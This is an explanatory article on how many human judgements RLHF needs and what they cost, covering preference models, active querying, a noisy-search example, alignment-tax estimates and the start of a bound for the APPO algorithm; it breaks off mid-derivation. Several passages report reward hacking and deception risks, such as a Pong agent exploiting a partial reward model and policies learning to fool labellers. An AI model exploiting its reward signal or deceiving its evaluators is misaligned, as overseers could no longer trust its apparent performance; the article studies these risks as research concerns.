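# The query complexity of learning from an expensive human oracle

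## What a human query is and how queries are counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores what the system does. For many tasks, such as writing a faithful summary or making a simulated robot do a good backflip, it is hard to write a formula for that number. But most people can watch two backflips and say which was better, and RLHF uses answers like these to build the reward.

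Each human judgement takes time, which costs money, so the number of judgements matters. An algorithm's query complexity is the number of judgements it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The term is older than RLHF. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) used it for the number of questions needed to single out one hypothesis from a list.

### The training loop

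The version of the loop that most people have in mind comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari video games and to move simulated robots. The loop starts with a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions or outputs (in a chatbot, the language model itself). The policy produces two pieces of behaviour, and a person says which is better. A second network, the reward model, is then trained so that its scores fit that answer and all the earlier ones. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its behaviour scores higher under the reward model. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and the loop repeats. Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel, so the policy's training did not have to pause for a person's answers.

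The contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on an average pair. They could choose either clip, declare a tie or press "can't tell". A tie went into the reward model's training data as half a vote for each clip. A "can't tell" used a human call but was left out of the data, so the number of calls could exceed the number of usable labels.

### The human oracle and the Bradley–Terry model

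Theorists call the source of the answers an oracle. A human oracle is a person or panel that answers one fixed kind of question whenever the algorithm requests an answer, and each request is a query. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes many kinds of question, including ratings, corrections and free-text comments, but the most common is a preference comparison between two outputs.

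People are not consistent, so the mathematics needs a model of how their answers vary. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A has reward 2.1 and B has reward 1.0. The difference is 1.1, so the formula gives A a 75% chance of winning the comparison. With equal rewards the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 0.2 it is only 55%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change A's chance, which depends only on the difference, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

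Fitting the reward model means using this formula to infer scores from people's recorded choices. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If the model assigned A a probability of 75%, the penalty is 0.29 if the person chose A and 1.39 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

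The model is a fairly strong assumption about people. It cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference between the options grows, which is wrong for contractors who sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues accounted for such mistakes by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which caps the chance of a correct answer at 95% however large the difference.

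### Samples, computation and queries

"Efficient" can mean three different things in this literature, and a method can be frugal by one measure and extravagant by another. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, keep the three apart:

- Statistical complexity concerns samples, meaning how often the policy has to act in its environment or write a response. Theorists often measure it by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always acting optimally.
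- Computational complexity is the amount of processing.
- Query complexity is the number of human calls.

In Wu and Sun's set-up, the algorithm runs two policies each round, records what both did, and then decides whether to request a comparison. A round without a comparison still uses samples and computation, but no human has to judge anything. Wu and Sun also point out that several earlier algorithms had good regret guarantees but required infeasible amounts of computation, even for problems with a small, finite set of states and actions.

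The Atari experiments show that a learner can use far more samples than queries. A run lasted 50 million timesteps and used 5,500 human comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 timesteps, so people saw at most 275,000 timesteps, or about 0.55% of the total. Watching the whole run at normal speed would have taken more than 900 hours, while the experiments took at most five hours of human labour. Christiano and colleagues put the reduction in human time at roughly three orders of magnitude.

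The reward model makes this possible. Reinforcement learning needs a score for nearly everything the policy does, and a person supplying those scores directly would have to watch all of it. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of some clips can score similar clips that nobody has seen, at machine speed. The policy can therefore also learn from behaviour that no person has labelled.

The same accounting applies to language models. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe an online algorithm that takes 64 prompts at a time, samples sixteen responses to each, and sends two of the sixteen for comparison. It then samples sixteen responses to each of 64 further prompts and sends none of them. That makes 2,048 responses for 64 queries, with the reward model ranking the rest. (The labeller in this experiment was a program standing in for people,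 but the ratio would be the same with people.)

Even a correct query count measures human effort only roughly, because some queries take more effort than others. Earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole trajectories, while Christiano and colleagues used short clips. The short-clip experiments needed about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time. When the oracle is a panel that votes, each query occupies several people. Two studies' counts are comparable only if "query" means about the same thing in both.

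### When to ask, and what to ask about

The savings in human queries depend on the reward model being right about behaviour that nobody compared. The model is most likely to be wrong about behaviour unlike anything in its data, and training pushes the policy towards such behaviour whenever the model overrates it. The timing of the queries therefore matters.

With offline feedback, people make all their comparisons before the policy trains, usually on outputs from the starting policy. With online feedback, they compare outputs from the current policy as it changes. One intermediate scheme, the "periodic" variant that Asghari and colleagues tested, gathers 400 batches of 64 comparisons, retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the comparisons so far, and uses the new policy to produce the next 25,600 pairs of outputs.

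When Christiano and colleagues gathered every comparison offline, at the start of training, an agent playing Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no later comparisons corrected it. Offline collection is still convenient because the labellers can finish their work before training starts.

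Researchers must also choose which pairs to show. The simple policy is to pick them at random, while active learning picks the pairs whose answers look most informative. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamplings of the data, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random choice.

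An uncertain prediction does not always justify a query. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more data can remove from randomness in the answers themselves. If two responses are equally good, people will keep splitting evenly over them, and a rule that selects only for 50–50 predictions will keep querying that pair. Disagreement between several reward models is a better signal, because the models can all learn that the pair is a toss-up and then stop disagreeing. Wu and Sun's algorithm uses this kind of signal, skipping the query when randomly drawn reward models roughly agree about the pair.

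Besides choosing which outputs to compare, an algorithm can influence which outputs the model produces. This matters because a good rule for choosing pairs helps little if the policy never produces responses worth asking about. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts passive exploration, which relies on the ordinary randomness of the model's responses, with active exploration, which adds a bonus to the training objective for uncertain but possibly valuable responses.

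### A worked example: finding a threshold

Suppose an assistant has a single setting for how long its answers run, with positions numbered 1 to 1,024. Low positions give acceptable answers, and from some unknown position upwards the answers are too long. The task is to find the first position that is too long. A query shows a person an answer at one position and asks whether it is too long. (This is a yes-or-no question and not a comparison, but the counting works the same way.)

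If the person never errs, the best first question is about position 512. "Too long" leaves positions 1 to 512 as candidates, and "fine" leaves 513 to 1,024. Each later question can also halve the candidates, so ten answers leave only one. Ten is the minimum because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^9 = 512$ cases. Ten questions at random positions would leave about 170 candidates on average. Halving depends on the candidates having an order. If each question could rule out only one candidate, the search might take 1,023 questions.

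Now let each answer be right with probability 0.75. Asking each of the ten questions once gives all correct answers only 5.6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$), and one wrong turn sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. The obvious repair is to ask each question $R$ times and take the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a wrong majority to

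$$e^{-2R(0.75-0.5)^2} = e^{-R/8}$$

There are ten steps, so the chance of an error anywhere is at most $10\,e^{-R/8}$. Keeping that below 5% requires $R \ge 8\ln 200 \approx 42.4$, which means 43 repeats per step and 430 calls in all, compared with 10 calls without noise.

This bound guarantees that 430 calls are enough, but the true requirement is lower. Nowak analyses the same repetition scheme with a looser constant, which would give 85 repeats and 850 calls. An exact binomial calculation gives 23 repeats and 230 calls. A theoretical bound can therefore be much larger than the number of calls the procedure needs.

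The scheme is simple but not optimal, because it throws away information by treating a vote of 43 to 0 the same as a vote of 22 to 21. Nowak's better method keeps a weight on each candidate and never eliminates any. It raises the weights of those that agree with the latest answer, then asks next where the weighted candidates split most evenly. His bound for a version of this method avoids the extra logarithmic factor that repetition adds. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound for noisy search that comes to roughly 50 calls here, ignoring terms that vanish for long lists.

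The calculation also assumes that repeated answers err independently, which is a strong assumption about people. Majority voting corrects random errors but not a bias that the answers share. Someone who misreads an answer once may well misread it the same way the next 42 times, and asking 43 different people does not help if they all share the misconception.

### What the number of queries depends on

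Changing one thing at a time in the example, with the same Hoeffding calculation throughout, shows which features of a problem drive the count.

| Case | Steps | Repeats per step | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1,024 candidates, answers 75% right, 95% confidence | 10 | 43 | 430 |
| About a million candidates ($2^{20}$) | 20 | 48 | 960 |
| Locate the threshold only to within a block of 16 positions | 6 | 39 | 234 |
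| 99.9% confidence | 10 | 74 | 740 |
| Answers 55% right | 10 | 1,060 | 10,600 |

A thousand times as many candidates requires only a little over twice as many calls here, because the number of calls grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Real reward models do not come from a list, so theorists instead use a dimension $d$, roughly the number of independent quantities that the answers must determine. For rules that draw a flat boundary through $d$-dimensional space, a list that covers all the possibilities to within an error $\epsilon$ has a length whose logarithm grows in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. A problem with many dimensions therefore requires many calls, even though a long list does not.

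Noise increases the number of calls far more. If the human's accuracy drops from 75% to 55%, the number of calls grows about 25-fold, because the repeats needed vary inversely with the square of the margin above 50%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, that margin depends on the gap, which is the difference in reward between the best option and the next best. Answers are right 75% of the time when the gap is 1.1 and 55% of the time when it is 0.2. For small gaps, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell the two options apart. The threshold example made the task easier than it would be in practice by holding accuracy at 75% throughout, since a real reviewer would find positions 511 and 512 much harder to judge than positions 1 and 1,024.

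Very large reward differences also cause trouble, because the better output wins almost every time and the answers then show which output is better but little about how much better it is. The bounds of Wu and Sun include a constant $\kappa$ for this effect. Under Bradley–Terry, $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, from about 5 when differences stay within 1 to about 22,000 when they can reach 10.

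The gap matters most when the task is to identify the single best option. Someone who will accept any option within $\epsilon$ of the best does not have to separate near-ties, so the number of queries depends on $\epsilon$ instead of the gap.

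## What human judgements cost and why the cost affects competitiveness

The cost of human supervision depends on the number of calls to the human and the price of each call. This cost affects competitiveness because a developer that supervises its systems closely may have rivals that don't. Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of building a system that does what its overseers intend, compared with one built without that care. Developers can easily pay a small tax, but a large one gives them a reason to pick a training method with less human supervision.

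### Why each new model needs new judgements

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 Atari experiments, had already made the economic argument in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*. He starts from image classification, where a photograph's label, such as "cat", stays correct whichever model trains on it, so the cost of one dataset can be spread over many models.

Feedback on a system's own outputs is specific to that system. Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. People could write good answers in advance, and every later system could train on the same list. But this training gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the written one, and it pushes the system to answer as a person would even where it could do better. Scoring the system's own answers avoids both problems, but the next system will give different answers, which nobody has scored. Even a single system changes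 its answers as it trains, so people have to keep scoring.

Systems that act in an environment have a further problem, because their actions affect which situations they face. A chatbot that makes odd mistakes will get odd complaints, and a dataset of ordinary human conversations has few examples of how to respond to such complaints.

Suppose a million judgements cost $2 million. If five models could share them, the cost would be $400,000 per model, but if each model needs its own, it is $2 million per model. Collecting separate judgements for each model is most expensive for the methods that rely most on people. Christiano thinks that more human interaction tends to make a system easier to control, so the expense counts against the methods he would prefer. He adds that the expense was already holding back research on them.

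Industry practice supports a milder version of the argument. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data works best when the outputs come from the model in training or a closely related model. Meta collected data for Llama 2, released in 2023, in 14 stages. This restriction doesn't apply to answers that people write themselves, which developers use in an earlier stage of training. Lambert also says that the need for fresh preference data is poorly documented, and that many new teams use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model instead of human data. So old judgements keep some of their value, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much.

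Fresh data takes time as well as money. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks going mostly to calibration. Buyers must book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. If the training team isn't ready when the data arrives, the data goes stale.

### The labelling bill as a share of training cost

A simple formula turns these costs into a tax:

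$$\text{alignment tax} = \frac{\text{human calls} \times \text{price per call}}{\text{total training cost}}$$

The total in the denominator leaves out the labels themselves. Here are two illustrative cases, with made-up prices and a training run that costs $100 million:

- 50,000 calls at $2 each cost $100,000, a tax of 0.1%.
- One million expert calls at $100 each cost $100 million, a tax of 100%.

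The second case has 20 times as many calls, and each costs 50 times as much, so the tax is a thousand times larger. A company would hardly notice the tax in the first case, but in the second it would double the cost of the model.

The numerator grows in proportion to the query counts from theory. In the threshold example, the number of calls rose by a factor of about 25 when the reviewers' accuracy fell from 75% to 55%. The same multiplier would raise the first tax from 0.1% to 2.5%, which is still bearable, and the second from 100% to 2,500%, which nobody would pay.

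The formula overstates the competitive handicap in one respect. A rival that cares nothing for safety still buys human judgements, because they make its product better, so the tax covers only the extra calls that careful supervision requires. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* in late 2022 that human feedback raised the preference scores of OpenAI's InstructGPT models as much as making the models over 100 times larger would have. When labels improve a product that much, a company has commercial reasons to buy them anyway, and they add almost no tax. The tax comes from judgements whose absence customers wouldn't notice, such as expert checks for subtle security holes in working code.

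The tax also matters less for some uses than for others. Leike planned to build an AI system that does alignment research. Such a system would not compete in a market against less carefully trained ones, so he thought a larger overhead would be acceptable as long as the total stayed manageable.

For products that do compete, there is little direct evidence of how much tax a company will accept. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a 2026 commentary on the document that the AI developer Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, interprets the filing as a refusal to slow development unless the whole industry does. According to the commentary, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI systems to improve AI systems, and the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Such filings are meant to reassure investors, so they are weak evidence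 of how much tax a company would accept, but they do show the pressure that Christiano's argument assumes.

### What pipelines have used and paid

The clearest label count from a developer is now several years old. Leike said that training InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, took about 50,000 comparisons and about 300,000 episodes. He called the amount of feedback "pretty moderate" and noted that people could have labelled every episode by hand. At the illustrative price of $2 per label, the comparisons would cost $100,000 and labelling every episode would cost $600,000.

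The blog post *The Economics of Alignment* uses a figure of one million preference pairs for Llama 2, 20 times as many as InstructGPT used. Public counts for later models are scarcer and harder to compare. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported about 140,000 samples for the reinforcement learning of its 2025 model MiniMax-M1, but these are training problems, and a problem with a checkable answer may need no human judgement during training. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the newest models, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

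**Prices for ordinary comparisons.** *The Economics of Alignment* gives a price of $0.20 to $0.50 for a simple annotation and, citing a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, up to $0.67 for a preference pair. Llama 2's million pairs would then cost between $300,000 and $670,000, before project management and quality control. A machine-generated podcast summary on Summify puts the cost of the same model's preference data at $6 million to $8 million, and the cost of computing at $3 million to $6 million.

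The two estimates of the labelling bill differ by a factor of about ten or more, and neither comes from Meta. As a percentage of the same computing cost, the tax is 5% to 22% on the low estimate and 100% to 267% on the high one. So even for a well-known model from 2023, outsiders can't tell whether the labels cost much less than the computing or more than twice as much.

Hourly pay gives a rough check. *Feeding the machine*, an article about the labelling industry, reports that the data vendor Surge AI paid its workers around $30 an hour. At that rate $2 buys four minutes of work, and $0.67 buys 80 seconds. Four minutes seems about right for reading two long answers with some care, and 80 seconds seems hurried. The vendor's own margin comes on top, so a laboratory's $2 buys less than four minutes. (The short video clips of 2017 were far cheaper to judge. Five hours of labour, enough for an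 Atari agent, would cost $150.)

Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI companies' demand has lifted sales at firms that hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade model answers. Reliable prices per judgement are hard to find. The $100 in the second illustrative case matches what Zhu and Kang assume for a high-quality training item in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, which is an assumption rather than an observed price. That amount would buy three hours and twenty minutes of work at $30 an hour, or one hour at an expert rate of, say, $100 an hour.

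Expert work also gets more expensive as models improve. In 2025 The Information quoted a linguistics expert who had been able to write three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model failed. With GPT-5, released that summer, he managed one or two. If his weekly pay stayed the same, each usable task cost roughly twice as much. He is one person in one field, and writing hard tasks is a different job from comparing answers. But a reviewer looking for rare mistakes in a strong model's work would also need more time to find each one.

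Buyers also pay for data they never use. Lambert expects them to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of data never reaches a final model. He puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, which would buy 250,000 judgements at $2 each or 5,000 at $100. If a buyer discards a quarter of its judgements, it effectively pays a third more for each one it keeps.

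Labelling is a large business. According to *Feeding the machine*, Surge reportedly had revenues of more than $1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI had $870 million. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg report that Scale expected $2 billion for 2025. They estimate that the main labelling firms' combined 2024 revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost of that year's leading models.

That ratio depends heavily on the denominator. Zhu and Kang count only the final training run of each model and leave out the experiments before it. Their own case of MiniMax-M1 shows how much this matters. They multiply its 140,000 samples by the assumed $100 to get $14 million, which is 28 times the $500,000 that the training run cost. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, took MiniMax's spending from the documents for its sale of shares in January 2026, and found $142 million of research computing in the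 first nine months of 2025. The same hypothetical $14 million is about 10% of that. (Zhu and Kang also say that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024. Growth that fast would mean that the whole 2023 market was only a few tens of millions of dollars, so the figure probably reflects one very fast-growing firm, Mercor, more than the total.)

Company accounts can at least put an upper limit on the labelling bill. Epoch AI splits the spending of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into computing, staff and a remainder. Labels bought from outside firms should fall in the remainder, but so do marketing, rent and everything else, so the labelling bill is probably much smaller than the remainder.

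The only figures for OpenAI come from press reports of internal forecasts. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives $500 million for one year's training data and says OpenAI expected to spend less later. It isn't clear which year the forecast refers to, and "training data" could include licensed text as well as human judgements. For comparison, The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports more than $9 billion for training in 2025, and a later report in The Decoder gives a planned $32 billion for 2026.

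The highest figure for a single company comes from *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a 2026 recruiter's guide, which says every major frontier laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on human data. The guide cites TIME magazine by way of micro1, which sells such data, so the figure is third-hand and comes through an interested party.

| Spending on data | Compared with | Ratio | Kind of evidence |
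|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, everything except computing and staff, January–September 2025: $86M | Its research computing: $142M | At most 61% | Company filing |
| Z.ai, everything except computing and staff, January–June 2025: $48M | Its research computing: $183M | At most 26% | Company filing |
| OpenAI, training data, year uncertain: $500M | Its training in 2025: over $9B | Under 6% | Reported forecasts |
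| OpenAI, training data, year uncertain: $500M | Its training plan for 2026: $32B | 1.6% | Reported forecasts |
| Any frontier laboratory, human data: about $1B a year | OpenAI's training plan for 2026: $32B | 3% | Vendor's claim |
| Labelling firms' revenue, 2024 | Final runs of leading 2024 models | 310% | Outside estimate |

Human data seems to be a few per cent of what a large developer spends on training. Computing budgets have also grown so fast that a fixed labelling bill keeps shrinking as a share of spending. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal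 use. One per cent of that $5.93 billion would buy about 30 million judgements at $2 each, or 590,000 at $100 each.

Much of the money in these totals buys tasks and expert demonstrations that make models more capable. A rival that was careless about alignment would buy those too, so none of the totals is an alignment tax in the strict sense. They show what the industry can afford when it expects a commercial return, but not what it would pay for supervision alone.

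### Whether future systems will need more judgements

In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022), the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton found good reasons for answering either "a lot" or "a little".

Larger pre-trained models learn a given task from fewer examples, which is one reason to expect that developers will need fewer human judgements. Developers might also need very good data only in the last few rounds of training. In the most optimistic case, a model learns from unlabelled material how people evaluate things, and then needs only a few labels to make that evaluation its goal. A few labels could be enough because the instruction to do what your overseers intend contains very little information for a model that already understands what it means.

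InstructGPT gives some support to this view. One answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, so 50,000 answers carry at most 6.25 kilobytes, about as much as a thousand words of plain text. That seems too little to teach a model good behaviour from scratch, so the labels more plausibly picked out behaviour that the model had mostly learned already from its training text.

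Hilton gives several reasons to expect a larger need for human judgements. Rewards carry little information, and reinforcement learning from scratch took tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master simple video games, so even large improvements in sample efficiency may leave the need high. He also doubts that developers should rely on models to do most of the evaluating. Such training could be unstable, and a model that knows exactly how its overseers evaluate it may exploit the process more easily. As models improve, people will also want them to do harder and more specialised work, so developers may have to specify more about how they should behave.

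In the comments, one commenter wanted to keep the total under a few hundred hours of human feedback, because a tax that small would be easy to pay. Hilton replied that recent systems had already used thousands of hours. He thought developers would probably accept a tax above 1% of training cost, "essentially because people don't want to die", and that this would pay for well over a hundred times as much data.

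His claim holds for large training budgets but not for small ones. At four minutes each, 50,000 comparisons take about 3,300 hours, which fits his "thousands". A hundred times as many would take about 330,000 hours and cost $10 million at $30 an hour. That is 10% of a $100 million training run, and a 1% tax would cover it only if training cost at least $1 billion. In 2026 the largest developers spend far more than that on training in a year, though they spread it over many runs. If each judgement cost $100, the five million judgements would cost $500 million, and a 1% tax would cover that only if the training budget were at least $50 billion.

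Other researchers worry that the need for human judgements could grow much faster, because after one weakness in the reward model is corrected, the policy may exploit another. The number of corrections needed depends on how far each one generalises. Suppose outputs vary in 20 yes-or-no features. If one correction fixes a feature wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction fixes only one exact combination of features, about a million are needed, which would cost about $2 million at $2 each or $105 million at $100 each. As tasks become more complex, the number of corrections grows linearly in the first case and exponentially in the second.

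Sceptics of this worry answer that RLHF already works with a moderate amount of data and gets more efficient as models grow, and they see no particular reason to expect the trend to reverse. That is a fair reply for tasks like InstructGPT's, but it is less convincing for tasks that people find hard to judge. The best-known results are also the successes, and there may be tasks that a pre-trained model represents poorly and for which RLHF would need far more labels. If such a task is valuable enough, companies will probably train systems to do it anyway, using a cheaper and less reliable measure of success. Their spending would then not show how much the human labels would have cost, because they would have chosen not to buy them.

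Forecasts of total data spending are just as far apart. *A Stargate for Data* predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, with laboratories investing about as much in data as in computing, though this includes licences for private datasets. The forecast that PC Gamer describes showed OpenAI's spending on data falling.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that human data is also limited by the quality of the best human work. Labelling companies have moved closer to that limit by replacing crowd workers with credentialed experts, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Beyond it, no one can supply a better demonstration at any price, so AI systems would have to produce the better data themselves. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because setting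 a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It also expects AI systems to discover learning algorithms that need no more examples than a person does. If they did, the number of calls to the human oracle might fall a long way, but people would still have to judge work better than their own.

### Many cheap judgements or a few careful ones

The formula multiplies calls by price, so the same money can buy many quick judgements or a few slow ones. In the threshold example, the exact calculation gave 230 calls for reviewers who are right 75% of the time. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time need only 50, because five repeats are enough at each of the ten steps. The careful reviewers therefore cost less overall only if they charge less than 4.6 times as much per call.

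This result again assumes independent errors. According to Leike, pairs of OpenAI's labellers agreed 70–80% of the time. If every labeller is equally accurate and errs independently, each must be right about 82–89% of the time, and majority votes would quickly produce reliable answers. But labellers may also agree because they share a bias, such as preferring the longer answer, which a majority vote can't correct. It is then better to pay someone without that bias, even at a very high price.

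A high price doesn't guarantee consistency, though. Leike also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. He estimates twelve hours of reviewing per paper, so at $100 an hour each verdict would cost $1,200. Leike takes the agreement as good news, given that writing a paper takes perhaps a hundred times as long as reviewing it. But such conferences reject most submissions, so two committees would often agree by chance.

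Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the tradeoff between the number of labels and their quality. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, to answer yes-or-no questions on standard language tasks. The careful labels were the correct answers from the datasets, and the cheap labels came from a much smaller model that often made mistakes. A careful label cost one unit of an invented currency, and a cheap label usually cost a tenth of a unit. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the careful ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The results below are averages over three tasks for the variant that worked best at most budgets, which put two worked examples before each question.

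| Budget (units) | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Cheap labels as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| 1,025 | 84% | 30% | about 4% |
| 4,097 | 88% | 0% | 0% |

With a very small budget, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because a few dozen careful ones could not train the model. With a mid-sized budget, most of the early improvement came from cheap labels. Once more of them added little, careful labels corrected the remaining errors. With enough money for a thousand or more careful labels, the cheap ones were hardly worth buying. When the cheap labels were better, the middle range was less distinct because cheap labels alone worked well enough.

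Larger models needed fewer carefully labelled examples, as Hilton expected. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Mallen and Belrose found that 256 or 1,024 such examples did not reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, but brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, reached 92% with only ten, the minimum OpenAI's training service allowed. OpenAI had already trained that model to answer questions, so its size may not be the main reason it needed so few.

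The experiment aimed to elicit knowledge that the models already had, and no human made any of the judgements. It also used fixed questions, so the model could not search for outputs that fool the labeller. Under RLHF the policy can, which makes cheap labels riskier. Hilton notes that when people make errors because the work is too hard for them, those errors reward the model for deceiving them, and that such errors become more common as models improve.

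The number of calls also affects how a company can manage quality. Hilton points out that a large dataset forces the developer to delegate, which means writing instructions, training labellers, checking their work and guarding against deliberate errors. A commenter on his post gave the example of Google, which employs thousands of people to rate search results and trains them with a 200-page handbook. With a small dataset, several people could examine each judgement, and Hilton suggests that the public could have a say in them. In *Feeding the machine*, Edwin Chen of Surge dismisses competing labelling vendors as "body shops" that try to substitute quantity for quality.

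Better algorithms make this choice easier. With $1 million to spend, a developer whose method needs 500,000 calls can pay $2 for each, which buys a few minutes of an ordinary worker's attention. If a better method reaches the same result with 10,000 calls, the developer can pay $100 for each and hire a specialist for an hour, at the same alignment tax.

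## Theory: how many comparisons a single-step choice needs

The number of calls is easiest to analyse when the system's answer to one prompt has no effect on which prompt comes next. Theorists call this setting a contextual dueling bandit. "Bandit" refers to a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who can find out which machine pays best only by playing. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. "Contextual" means that the best choice depends on the circumstances, here the prompt.

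Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use this setting to work out how few comparisons a learner needs. In each round, the learner sees a prompt $x$, picks two answers, and decides whether to request a comparison. If it does, a person chooses between the answers randomly, following the Bradley–Terry model. If it doesn't, it still delivers the answers but gets no information. The learner should keep both the number of requests and the regret low. Ji and colleagues measure regret on the first answer of each pair.

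They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features:

$$r(x,y)=\theta_1\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(x,y)$$

The features $\phi$ might be an answer's length, its politeness and the number of sources it cites. The learner can compute them for any answer, but it doesn't know their weights $\theta$. A comparison gives information only about the weights of features that differ between the two answers, so comparing two equally long answers doesn't help the learner find the weight on length.

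Here, the gap $\Delta$ is the smallest amount, across all prompts, by which a suboptimal answer falls short of the best answer to the same prompt.

### How APPO decides when to call the human

Ji and colleagues call their algorithm APPO, for active proximal policy optimization. It needs a number for how little the past comparisons reveal about a new pair. Let $z$ be the list of feature differences between two answers. The uncertainty about the pair is

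$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{bought pairs}} z_i z_i^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the formula work before the first purchase. Suppose two answers differ by 1 in a single feature, and the learner has already bought $n$ comparisons of that kind. Then $u$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 after 100 comparisons and 0.01 after 10,000. The human's answers don't appear in the formula. Only the choice of pairs matters.

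Each round then has five steps:

1. Fit the weights to all the comparisons bought so far.
2. Draw one answer at random as a baseline.
3. For every possible answer, estimate its reward advantage over the baseline and add a bonus $\beta u$. The constant $\beta$ is large enough that, with high probability, the total is at least the true advantage.
4. Pick the answer with the highest total, and look at $u$ for this answer and the baseline.
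5. If $u$ is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, deliver the pair without calling the human and change nothing. If $u$ is above $\Gamma$, buy a comparison and add it to the data.

In the last step in the 2024 paper, APPO redraws the first answer from a separate, gradually updated policy before asking the human to compare the pair. The proof assumes that the pair the human sees exceeds the threshold, but the redrawn pair might not. If the algorithm instead asks for a comparison of the pair it has just tested, the problem is fixed and both of the paper's bounds still follow. The derivation below uses that version.

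### Why about $d^2/\Delta^2$ comparisons are enough

Start with the number of purchases for a given threshold. If the answers differ in only one feature at a time, the learner has to buy about $1/\Gamma^2$ comparisons for each feature before $u$ falls to $\Gamma$, so $d$ features require about $d/\Gamma^2$. For pairs that differ in several features at once, a standard result called the elliptical potential lemma gives nearly the same count. It says that the sum of $u^2$ over all the purchases can't exceed $2d$ times a logarithm. Each of the $N$ purchases adds more than $\Gamma^2$ to that sum, so

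$$N\,\Gamma^2 \;\le\; 2d\times\text{(a logarithm)}$$

and $N$ is at most about $d/\Gamma^2$, up to logarithms.

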